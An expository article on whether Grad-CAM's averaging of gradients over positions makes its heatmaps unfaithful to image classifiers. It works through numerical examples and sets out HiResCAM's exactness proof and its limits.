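# Does gradient averaging make Grad-CAM heatmaps unfaithful to the model?

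## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap, and what it means for one to be faithful

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. Given a trained network, a picture and a class such as "train", it produces a heatmap over the picture, whose bright areas should be the ones that pushed the network towards "train". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2017), and it spread widely, including into medical imaging. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on this family of heatmaps and still treats gradient-based methods as the reference point for most of the research.

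Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argued that Grad-CAM's heatmap sometimes highlights places the network did not use, because the method averages gradients over all positions. Their replacement, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. To judge their objection, we need to know where the averaging happens and what it means for a network to "use" a place in a picture, which is less obvious than it sounds.

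### From picture to class score

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, or channel. Each number in the grid is called an activation, and it is large where the input matches the filter's pattern and near zero elsewhere. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so the top-left cell corresponds to the top-left of the image. Each cell also has a receptive field, the set of pixels that can influence it, and in late layers this field extends well beyond the patch directly under the cell. The grids are also coarse in late layers. For example, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard network in this literature, produces grids of 14 by 14 cells.

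The head is everything after the layer under study. It takes in the feature maps and outputs a class score for each class, a raw number that a final step converts into a probability. Some heads stack several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Simpler heads take the mean of each feature map's cells (global average pooling) and then a weighted sum of those means.

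Grad-CAM also uses the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes as an activation changes. Each cell of every channel has its own gradient value, and a single backward pass through the head computes them all.

### CAM, the method that Grad-CAM generalized

With the simple kind of head, one can read off where the score came from. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built class activation mapping (CAM) on this. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a grid, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that the final layer gives channel $k$ for class $c$. The class score is then

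$$s_c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The second form only swaps the order of the sums, but it splits the score into one term per position. Those terms, without the constant $1/Z$, are the CAM heatmap:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Take an invented network with two channels and a grid of four cells. The first channel has activation 4 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. The second has 2 in the top-right and bottom-left cells and 0 elsewhere. Both channels average to 1, so with class weights of 3 and −1 the score is 2. The CAM map has 12 at top left, −2 at top right and bottom left, and 0 at bottom right, and those four numbers again average to 2. Nothing has gone missing between the map and the score. (Real networks often add a constant, the bias, which belongs to no position; Zhou and colleagues set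 it to zero because it hardly affected performance.)

CAM only works on a network with this head. VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so a user who wants a CAM map must replace them with global average pooling and retrain. Zhou and colleagues found that this usually lowered classification performance by one or two percentage points. AlexNet got worse by more, with its top-1 error rising from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%. The heatmap is also for the retrained network rather than the one the user wanted to explain. A network that writes captions or answers questions about a picture may be unable to use such a head.

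Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the same kind of map for existing networks, without changing the architecture or retraining. Only the CAM architecture has a single weight $w^c_k$ per channel to look up, so for other networks they estimated one from gradients.

### The Grad-CAM recipe

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in those maps, $\partial s_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
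3. Average the gradients over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

4. Form the weighted sum of the feature maps and set negative values to zero (the function that does this is the ReLU):

$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} \right).$$

5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the picture by interpolation, and lay it over the picture in colour.

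Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last convolutional layer because, as Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned, its channels respond to meaningful things such as object parts, and it keeps the spatial layout that fully connected layers lose. They added the ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes spread onto things other than that class and located objects less well. For VGG-16, the method computes 196 numbers, and the interpolation in step 5 fills in the rest, which makes the finished heatmap look smooth.

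On the invented four-cell network, the recipe gives the same answer as CAM. Every gradient is 3/4 in the first channel and −1/4 in the second, so averaging changes nothing, and the weighted sum is the CAM map divided by four. In a network with a different head, gradients within a channel can differ from cell to cell, and step 3 replaces them all with their mean.

People act on heatmaps, so it matters whether they are right. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. The heatmaps were useful because they helped reveal this bias, which a method that always highlighted the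 white coat would have hidden.

### Faithful is not the same as plausible

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the network computed, and plausible if it convinces a person who looks at it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) emphasized this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies equally to images. They worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They also argued that human raters cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who knew what the model had done would not need the explanation.

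Draelos and Carin's example is a picture of a train. Trains in photographs nearly always stand on tracks, so a network given only the label "train" can do well by recognizing tracks. If it does, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tracks, and most viewers will think it is broken. The same goes for boats and water. Before the dispute about Grad-CAM, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) pointed out in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* that labels for whole images do not contain the information needed to separate an object from a background that always comes with it.

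Researchers nevertheless often grade heatmaps against outlines of objects. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the highlighted region and the outline share, divided by the area that they cover together. Draelos and Carin argue that IoU must never be used to measure whether an explanation is correct, because it assumes that the network used the object. Networks sometimes don't, which is why people want explanations. For the network that relies on tracks, a false map that covers the locomotive gets a better IoU than a faithful map. They also object to asking people how well a heatmap fits the object, since that amounts to estimating an IoU by eye.

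This seems right, and Kolesnikov and Lampert's own experiment shows how much a map can improve on one of the two qualities while getting worse on the other. They started from CAM maps for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They grouped the highlighted regions by appearance, had a person mark which groups were background, and deleted those from the maps. The person marked at least one group as background in 182 classes. Deleting the background raised the share of correct boxes for "speedboat" from 42% to 80%. But the CAM map was high in the deleted regions, so they had been adding to the class score, and the boxes improved because the maps left out part of what the network had computed.

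Newer medical studies find the same gap with other measures. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier with an extra objective that made its Grad-CAM maps more consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the map then fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. But when they removed or restored highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction, one score improved, one got worse and one did not change. Overlap can be high even when the heatmap doesn't determine where the box goes. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, kept the size of the boxes drawn from heatmaps but chose their positions without using the heatmaps. For an enlarged heart, the moved boxes scored a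 perfect 1.0, presumably because the heart is in much the same place in every chest X-ray.

IoU still has one legitimate use in Draelos and Carin's scheme. If a map is already known to be faithful, a low overlap suggests that the network relies on background. They also claim that the only way to know whether a method is faithful is to prove it, but this goes beyond what the argument supports. The argument rules out human-drawn outlines as the reference, but it leaves room for experiments on the network itself. For example, if a network's builders cut it off from part of the picture, they know it cannot have used that part.

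### Two meanings of "the network used this place"

For a network whose head is a single linear layer, with or without pooling, the first meaning is exact. Such a head may give every cell of every channel a weight of its own, $w^c_{k,ij}$, and with a bias $b_c$ the score is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij}.$$

The inner sum is the contribution of position $(i,j)$, the amount it adds to or subtracts from the class score. We can then ask whether the Grad-CAM heatmap matches each position's contribution, up to a common scale. Draelos and Carin mean "used" in this sense of contributing to the class score. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, because an explanation is an approximation, and they would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness than collect counterexamples. We can measure the degree here by asking how large the mismatches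 are and how often they occur.

In the second sense, the network used a place if changing the pixels there changes the score. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM in this sense by covering patches of a picture one at a time, recording how much the class score moved, and comparing the resulting map with the heatmap. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation (1 for identical orderings of the patches, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods, but the margin is small and both correlations are low. CAM also needs a modified network, so the two figures probably describe different models.

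CAM scores rather low by the second meaning of faithful, even though on its own architecture a CAM map is the exact list of contributions and so cannot be wrong by the first. Qiu repeated the comparison on chest X-rays with two networks of this type and got correlations of 0.22 and 0.16 for CAM, with Grad-CAM slightly lower in both. Some of the shortfall may come from comparing a 7-by-7 map with a 16-by-16 grid of covered patches.

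Each contribution belongs to a cell, and each cell draws on pixels from a wide area. Covering a patch therefore disturbs many cells at once, and filters may also respond to the edges of the cover. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that shows the difference between a cell's contribution and a pixel's influence. They took a variant of VGG-16 and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps to the head. Cells in those rows contribute nothing, whatever the picture, but only the bottom 24% of the picture has no influence on the score. In the band above that, about 40% of the picture's height, the cells contribute nothing but the pixels can still matter, because they fall within the receptive fields of cells higher up.

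The pixel test also depends on what replaces the pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested Grad-CAM on a breast-MRI classifier built on a transformer, a different type of network to which researchers have adapted the method. They removed patches in the order that the heatmap ranked them and summarized the model's confidence as they did so in one number, where lower is better. When they painted the patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order. When they used the same classifier and heatmaps but blocked the patches inside the network instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512.

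Contributions avoid that difficulty because nobody has to decide what a missing piece of the image looks like. But they are exact only when the head is linear, and they describe cells of a feature map, which is stretched over the pixels for viewing. Even a perfect map of contributions wouldn't tell a radiologist whether the model would have made the same diagnosis with the heart covered up, because that question is about pixels. Draelos and Carin make the narrower criticism that Grad-CAM can mark a cell as evidence for a class when the cell adds nothing to the class score or lowers it.

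## What is lost when gradients are averaged over positions

The dispute is about step 3 of the recipe, which leaves each channel with a single weight for its whole feature map.

### One weight for a whole feature map

Multiplying a grid by one positive weight preserves its pattern, so a cell that was twice as active as its neighbour still has twice the value. A negative weight flips every sign but otherwise leaves the pattern the same. But the gradients may vary a lot within the grid. The head may raise the class score for a feature in one cell, leave the score unchanged for the same feature in another and lower it in a third. Draelos and Carin object that averaging the gradients removes these differences.

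Suppose a channel responds to smooth blue surfaces. For the class "boat", a head with a separate weight for each position might give the channel positive weights at the bottom of the picture, where blue is usually water, and weights near zero at the top, where it is usually sky. Grad-CAM has one weight for the whole channel, so if the channel highlights the water in the heatmap, it highlights the sky too. When the head is a single fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, so step 3 averages numbers that the network learned separately for each position.

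Selvaraju and colleagues called the averaged gradient a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow. It measures how strongly the score responds, per cell, when all of a channel's activations rise by the same small amount. Draelos and Carin accept that it indicates which features matter for the class in the image overall, so one could reasonably use a Grad-CAM map to show where those features occur. Selvaraju and colleagues made the stronger claim that the map represents "where the model has to look to make the particular decision". But a feature can matter overall and still occur in a place where it has no effect on the score.

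### False highlighting

A small invented example has one channel, a grid of two rows and two columns, and a linear head with no bias.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Contribution | Grad-CAM, before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0.75 |

The contributions add up to the class score of 5. The last column is each activation multiplied by 0.25, the mean of the four gradients.

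Only the top-left cell raised the score, yet Grad-CAM gives all four cells a positive value. The top-right and bottom-left cells had no effect because their gradients are zero. The bottom-right cell lowered the score by 3, but Grad-CAM ranks it second because it has the second-highest activation. With one channel and a positive weight, Grad-CAM always ranks the cells by activation, regardless of how the head uses those activations.

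*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) shows the same fault using the theory of fair credit assignment. Its dummy axiom requires that an input with no effect on the output get no credit. The paper's example is a search engine that scores how similar two pictures are. A mask removes the left half of one picture's feature maps before they can affect the score, so the gradients in that half are zero. The averaged weight is then half the mean gradient of the right half. Grad-CAM applies this weight to both halves, so credit that belongs to the right half spreads over the left half, which cannot have influenced the score.

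### Omission

Averaging can also erase evidence from the heatmap. For example, a channel might have only two cells, one with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 1, and the other with an activation of 0 and a gradient of −1. The first cell contributes the entire score of 5, but the gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight and the map is blank.

The error comes from the gradient in the second cell, where the feature is absent. The feature would have lowered the class score if it had appeared there, but it didn't, so it had no effect on the score. Step 3 still averages all gradients equally, including those in cells where the channel's activation is zero. If the second gradient were −3 instead of −1, the contributions and the score would be unchanged, but the channel's weight would fall to −1 and the first cell would get −5. The only cell that produced the score would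 then appear to be the strongest evidence against the class.

False highlighting makes a user believe that the network relied on a region it ignored, while omission hides a region it did rely on. Omission is arguably worse for anyone auditing a model. As one reason for wanting explanations, Draelos and Carin cite a classifier that predicted pneumonia from metal tokens in the X-ray. If the heatmap left the token dark, the user would have no reason to suspect that the classifier relied on it.

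### How large the gap is

A short derivation from the definitions gives the size of the error at each cell. Write $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the class score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$, and $\alpha_k$ for its mean over the $Z$ cells of channel $k$. With a linear head, a cell contributes $C_{ij} = \sum_k g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$, and Grad-CAM gives it $G_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}$ before the ReLU. The difference is

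$$G_{ij} - C_{ij} = \sum_k \left( \alpha_k - g^k_{ij} \right) A^k_{ij}.$$

In the four-cell example, the differences are −7 at top left, 0.5 at top right, 0.25 at bottom left and 3.75 at bottom right, which match the table.

A channel adds to the averaging error at a cell only if it is active there and its gradient there differs from the channel's mean gradient. When each channel's gradient is the same in every cell, as in CAM's architecture, the error is zero everywhere. Because inactive channels add no error, false highlights fall on places where the network detected something. They are probably harder to spot for this reason, since they coincide with an object or texture that a viewer can see.

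Adding up the errors over the whole map gives a second identity. For any channel, the sum of gradient times activation equals $Z$ times the product of their means plus $Z$ times their covariance. The first part is what Grad-CAM assigns to the channel in total, so

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} - \sum_{i,j} G_{ij} = Z \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}\left( g^k, A^k \right),$$

where the covariance over the cells is the mean of the products minus the product of the means. In the example, the mean of the products is 5/4 = 1.25 and the product of the means is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625. The covariance is 0.625, and four times that is 2.5. The contributions total 5 and the Grad-CAM values total 2.5, so the identity holds. In the first omission example the covariance accounts for the entire score.

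With a linear head, the contributions add up to the score apart from the bias, so the covariance measures how much of the score the Grad-CAM total misses. Fanale (2026) notes in *GRALIS* that Grad-CAM lacks completeness, the property of adding up to the score. Fanale also equates the map before the ReLU with the first-order Taylor term of the score, but this is too strong. The Taylor term multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell, whereas Grad-CAM multiplies it by the mean gradient over all cells. On a 14 by 14 grid, the cell's own gradient has a weight of 1/196 in that mean.

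A map can be wrong even when the covariance is zero. If both cells of a channel have an activation of 2 and the gradients are 3 and −1, the contributions are 6 and −2, while Grad-CAM gives 2 and 2. Both maps total 4, but Grad-CAM is wrong in both cells. Correcting the total doesn't fix this kind of error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each gradient by the activation in its cell before averaging. In the four-cell example, this raises the channel's weight from 0.25 to 0.5, apart from a constant factor. The values become 2, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the score of 5. However, the variant still has one weight per channel, so the two maps are identical after rescaling.

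### Many channels: when the errors cancel and when they add

The argument so far concerns the limits on what each channel can show. Real networks have many channels (those Draelos and Carin tested end with 512), and their sum can vary across the image in ways that no single channel can. Summing the channels also sums their errors, which may have opposite signs.

Adding a second channel to the four-cell example shows both possibilities. Suppose its activation is 1 at top right and 0 elsewhere, and its gradient is −2 at top left and 0 elsewhere. No cell in this channel has both a nonzero activation and a nonzero gradient, so the channel contributes nothing and the score is still 5. But its mean gradient is −0.5, so it adds −0.5 at top right and cancels the false 0.5 from the first channel. If the gradient at top left is +2 instead, the second channel adds another 0.5 at top right. That cell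 then reaches 1, as bright as the only cell that raised the score, although the true contributions have not changed.

The errors should mostly add up when an unused part of the picture resembles a used part. For example, if a picture shows two cats and the network cannot use the lower one, channels that respond to fur and ears will tend to get positive weights from the upper cat. These channels are also active on the lower cat, so most of the errors there are positive. If the unused part shows something unrelated, the channels active there may have weights of both signs, so that the errors partly cancel. With 256 channels and errors of size 1, the total is 256 if the signs all agree and typically about 16 if they are random.

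Draelos and Carin traced one such sum in a trained network, using one photograph and the top 12 channels for each method. Grad-CAM and their element-wise alternative shared ten of the 12. In this case, averaging put more emphasis on channels that happened to cover more of the object, and the highlighted area grew. They suggest that Grad-CAM may expand its maps by over-emphasizing the top channels, but this is their interpretation of one example.

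Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a theorem about random errors in a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. The weights are random, except that the linear weights for the lower half of the grid are set to zero, so the network does not use those cells. Grad-CAM's weight for each channel is then a random number with mean zero. At an unused cell, the sum over channels also has mean zero, but the errors cancel only partly, and the spread of the sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of channels. Four times as many channels therefore give errors about twice as large.

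The theorem applies to an untrained network, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues name as its main limitation. They cite work showing that networks stay close to their initial weights during training in certain regimes, but finding out how often a trained network shows the same errors requires measurements.

### What ReLU and rescaling do to the errors

As Fanale points out, Grad-CAM applies the ReLU to the sum over channels. This can hide an error. If an unused cell gets −0.5 by mistake, the ReLU turns it into the correct value, zero. The ReLU also makes an omission look milder, because the cell that contributed 5 but received −5 is set to zero and appears dark.

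The ReLU removes negative errors but not positive ones, so the errors that survive are all false highlights. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' random network, the errors at an unused cell average zero before the ReLU. Setting the negative errors to zero raises the average to about 0.4 times the original spread. Their theorem puts a lower limit on this average for any network with more than 20 filters, wherever the image patch behind the cell is not completely black. The limit depends on how bright the patch is, not on whether the head uses the cell.

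The order of operations also matters. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) notes that LayerCAM, a related method, sets negative gradients to zero before summing over channels, which generally gives a different map. For example, suppose two channels have activations of 2 and 3 at some cell, with weights of 1 and −1. The weighted sum is −1, so a ReLU on the sum gives 0. Setting the negative weight to zero first gives 2 instead. So in Grad-CAM, channels with negative weights can at least cancel false highlights before the ReLU.

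Rescaling the map by dividing by its largest value hides the largest error in the four-cell example, where Grad-CAM gives the top-left cell 1 instead of 8. That cell is the brightest in both maps, so it ends up at 1 either way. The same step makes the smaller errors conspicuous. A false value of 0.75 is small next to a contribution of 8, but in the finished map it gives the bottom-right cell, which lowered the score, three quarters of full brightness. If the rescaling also subtracts the smallest value, the false highlight at bottom left disappears and the one at bottom right drops to two thirds.

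The random network shows how much rescaling can magnify false values. If we drop the pooling step and use a 14 by 14 grid of cells, we calculate under the theorem's assumptions that the typical Grad-CAM value is about one twentieth of the typical contribution of a used cell with the same activations. The false values would be faint on the original scale, but averaging has shrunk the values at the used cells just as much, so rescaling stretches both to full brightness.

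Omission and rescaling together can reverse the ranking of cells in a heatmap. Suppose the two-cell channel with activations of 5 and 0 and gradients of 1 and −1 is joined by a second channel with activations of 0 and 1 and gradients of 0 and 0.2. The cells contribute 5 and 0.2, for a score of 5.2. Grad-CAM gives the first channel a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 0.1, so the map's values are 0 and 0.1. Rescaling turns the 0.1 into 1, so the heatmap shows the second cell at full brightness and leaves the first cell dark, although the first cell supplied 96% of the score.

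## How HiResCAM works and what its proof establishes

All the errors described so far come from step 3 of the recipe, and Draelos and Carin's remedy is to leave that step out. Their method, High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping (HiResCAM), multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell and then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}.$$

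HiResCAM keeps Grad-CAM's other steps, including the ReLU and the rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the methods of this family in a common notation, in which Grad-CAM weights each channel by a single number and HiResCAM weights it by a grid the same size as the feature map. In Captum, a library of explanation methods, the Grad-CAM code averages the gradients in one step, and deleting that step gives HiResCAM.

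The name HiResCAM is a little misleading, because the map has no more cells than Grad-CAM's. Draelos and Carin use "high resolution" to mean that the map keeps the differences in size and sign within a channel that averaging blurs. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) describes HiResCAM's advantage over Grad-CAM as a finer level of detail, but Draelos and Carin care more about whether that detail is faithful to the model.

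### The proof

The proof concerns a network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. That layer takes all the activations as one long list. With 512 channels of 14 by 14 cells, the list has 100,352 entries, and the layer has a separate weight for each entry and each class. Flattening the grids into a list only rearranges them, so every entry, and therefore every weight, still belongs to a known channel and position. As before with a linear head, the class score is

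$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij}.$$

1. Take the gradient of the score with respect to one activation. Only one term contains that activation, so the gradient is its weight: $\partial s_c / \partial A^k_{ij} = w^c_{k,ij}$.
2. Put this into the HiResCAM formula, which becomes $H_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij}$.
3. Compare this with the score. It is the inner sum, which is the contribution of position $(i,j)$.
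4. Add up all the cells. The total is $s_c - b_c$, the class score minus the bias.

HiResCAM involves no approximation. At each position, it adds up the same products that the last layer computes to get the score. Grad-CAM instead averages that layer's weights, and the network never uses this average.

The bias disappears in step 1 because it does not depend on the activations. Draelos and Carin consider this appropriate, since the bias is the same for every image and so cannot explain anything about a particular one. They add that Zhou and colleagues did not need to set the bias to zero for CAM. Because the map omits the bias, a class can get a high score with little in its map to account for it.

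Draelos and Carin compare the last layer to an ordinary regression. In a model such as $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the coefficients describe the model in general, while the products $w_1 x_1$ and $w_2 x_2$ explain its output for one case. HiResCAM gives those products for a regression whose inputs are the activations. The proof starts from these activations, so it does not explain how the many convolutional layers produced them.

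### The four-cell example again

Here are both methods on the one-channel network from the table above, whose score was 5.

| Cell | Activation × gradient | HiResCAM, before ReLU | HiResCAM, finished | Grad-CAM, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 × 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 2 × 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 1 × 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | 3 × (−1) | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |

The finished maps are the ReLU outputs divided by their largest value. HiResCAM highlights the one cell that raised the score and leaves the other three dark.

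In the example at the end of the previous section, the two cells contributed 5 and 0.2, but Grad-CAM highlighted only the second. HiResCAM also corrects this omission, giving the cells values of 5 and 0.2, or 1 and 0.04 after rescaling.

Setting the top-left activation to zero would lower the score by exactly 8, from 5 to −3, and setting the bottom-right activation to zero would raise it by 3. With a linear head, each cell's value equals the drop in score when all the channels at that position are set to zero together.

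In a sense, HiResCAM is faithful by definition, because "contribution" was defined as the sum that HiResCAM computes. Draelos and Carin measured how far each method's maps lay from the locations that the model used, for 20 classes and two networks, and HiResCAM's distance was 0 in every case. They say that the zeros follow from the proof, so they are not separate experimental evidence. The proof reduces the dispute to whether contributions to the class score are what a user wants to know. If they are, HiResCAM is right on these networks and Grad-CAM is at best an approximation.

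### The exact guarantee

If a network feeds the activations of its last convolutional layer directly into one fully connected layer, each value in the HiResCAM map at that convolutional layer, before the ReLU, equals that position's contribution to the raw class score.

The guarantee is weaker after the ReLU. The map is positive at every cell that raised the score on balance and zero everywhere else, and the positive cells keep their proportions. But the values no longer add up to the score (in the example they add up to 8 instead of 5), and the evidence against the class remains only in the signed map. Captum leaves the ReLU out of its Grad-CAM by default for this kind of reason, and the same choice makes sense for HiResCAM. Dividing by the largest value then removes the scale, so a bright patch in one picture may represent a much smaller contribution than an equally bright patch in another.

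It also matters that the ReLU comes before the rescaling. If a program skips the ReLU and rescales the signed map to the range from 0 to 1, the −3 in the example becomes 0, and the two cells that contributed nothing become 3/11, or about 0.27. Those two cells now look like weak evidence for the class, although the map was correct before the rescaling.

HiResCAM computes each cell of the heatmap by adding up the effects of hundreds of channels. A dark cell therefore had no net effect on the score, but the network did not necessarily ignore it. If one channel contributes 6 and another contributes −6, the cell is dark, even though removing either contribution alone would have changed the score.

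The guarantee also covers only one class score at a time, and classifiers usually compare several. Suppose the four-cell network has a second class, for which the cells contribute 8, 0, 0 and −5, giving a score of 3. The softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, gives the first class about 88% and the second about 12%. The top-left cell is the brightest in both maps, but it raised both scores equally and so favoured neither class. The first class won because the bottom-right cell lowered its score by 3 and the second class's score by 5, yet that cell is black in the finished HiResCAM map for the first class.

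*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) argues that HiResCAM has a fundamental fault when there are more than two classes, because the explanation can change a lot while the prediction stays the same. Adding the same pattern to every class's map changes every score by the same amount, so the softmax returns the same probabilities. This is a problem when training a network with a penalty on background highlights, since the network can change the penalized maps without changing its predictions. The paper's alternative, ContrastiveCAM, explains why the model prefers one class to another, so a pattern common to both maps cancels. The paper notes that HiResCAM is already contrastive for a yes-or-no classifier with a single output.

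The proof still holds, because HiResCAM is exact for the score it explains. But Draelos and Carin often describe the method as showing the locations used for each *prediction*, which is more than they proved when there are several classes. Someone who asks why the model predicted a train rather than a bus should subtract the signed bus map from the signed train map.

### Which networks the guarantee leaves out

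In the body of their paper, Draelos and Carin say they have no proof that either HiResCAM or Grad-CAM highlights only relevant locations when a network ends in several fully connected layers, although both can be computed for such a network. They knew of no gradient-based method that could guarantee this for every architecture and layer while still distinguishing between classes. The abstract, however, presents HiResCAM's guarantee without mentioning any condition on the network.

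The guarantee therefore doesn't cover VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. It also doesn't cover a network with a suitable ending if the user computes the map at an earlier layer, because the convolutional layers after it then become part of the head. Maps in these cases may still be right, but the argument above can't establish whether they are.

For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with CAM's head or HiResCAM on any network that ends in a single fully connected layer. On a network with CAM's head, CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM all give the same final map. The advice concerns the choice of network as well as the choice of heatmap method. To follow it, a hospital that already runs a classifier with a deeper head would have to replace the head and retrain, which is the inconvenience Grad-CAM was invented to avoid.

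People also use HiResCAM where the proof does not apply. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses it to explain how detectors find animals in aerial photographs. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, the paper takes the feature maps from the last block of the backbone, well before the final outputs. Its reason for using HiResCAM is that multiplying position by position gives higher spatial fidelity, which matters when the animals are small or partly hidden. That may well be true, but it is an expectation about how the maps behave and does not follow from the proof.

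### Older and newer relatives

An older method, Gradient × Input, already used this multiplication at the pixel level. It multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. Draelos and Carin point out that HiResCAM would be identical to Gradient × Input if it were applied to the image instead of a feature map. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) divides a network into two parts, treats the first as preprocessing and explains only the second. If the network is divided at the feature maps, HiResCAM is Gradient × Input applied to the second part, with the feature maps as the input.

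The formula comes with a proof when it is applied just before a single fully connected layer, because the gradient there is a fixed weight. Zeroing a cell therefore changes the score by exactly the amount in the map. As Rao and colleagues note, the products of pixels and gradients also add up to the class score, apart from biases, in any piecewise linear network (one made of linear pieces, such as a network with ReLUs). But the proof does not carry over to pixels in such a network, because the gradient at a pixel can change when the picture changes.

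Because the weights are fixed, a program can read them straight from the layer during training and compute the HiResCAM map without an extra backward pass. Including the map in the training objective therefore adds little computation.

Rao and colleagues also mention that Gradient × Input at the final layer already had another name, DetGrad-CAM, which comes from work on object detectors. In *Adversarial Patches Exploiting Contextual Reasoning in Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) showed that a small patch of specially optimized pixels near the corner of a digital image could make a detector miss objects elsewhere in the image. As a defence, they trained the detector with a penalty on gradients outside the box around each object. They summed the gradients over channels but kept the positions separate, because averaging over positions would mix gradients from inside and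 outside the box. Under attack, the defended detector had a mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors) of 64.8%, compared with 56.2% without the defence.

In the 2020 version, retitled *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha and colleagues added DetGrad-CAM, which uses HiResCAM's formula with the ReLU included. They added it because averaging loses the location when a class appears several times. In a picture with three boats, for example, a detector gives each boat its own confidence score, and a user may want to know what led to one of those scores. Grad-CAM's single weight per channel cannot separate that boat from the other two.

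Draelos and Carin, whose paper appeared later that year, call the limitation previously unrecognized. That seems too strong, because Saha and colleagues had already seen the same problem and fixed it in the same way. Draelos and Carin added the proof and explained how the formula relates to CAM.

LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, introduced in 2021, looks almost identical but follows a different rule. It also weights position by position, but with the negative gradients already set to zero:

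$$L^{\text{Layer}}_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right) A^k_{ij} \right).$$

On the four-cell example, LayerCAM gives 8, 0, 0 and 0, the same as HiResCAM after its ReLU. The two methods always match when there is one channel and no negative activations. With several channels they can differ, as in the earlier cell with contributions of 2 and −3, which LayerCAM highlights and HiResCAM does not.

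If the activations are never negative, LayerCAM's value at each cell exceeds HiResCAM's signed value by the total evidence against the class there. Both maps are zero at cells where all the gradients are zero, so LayerCAM avoids false highlights there. But it can highlight a cell that lowered the score overall, and HiResCAM's guarantee does not apply to LayerCAM.

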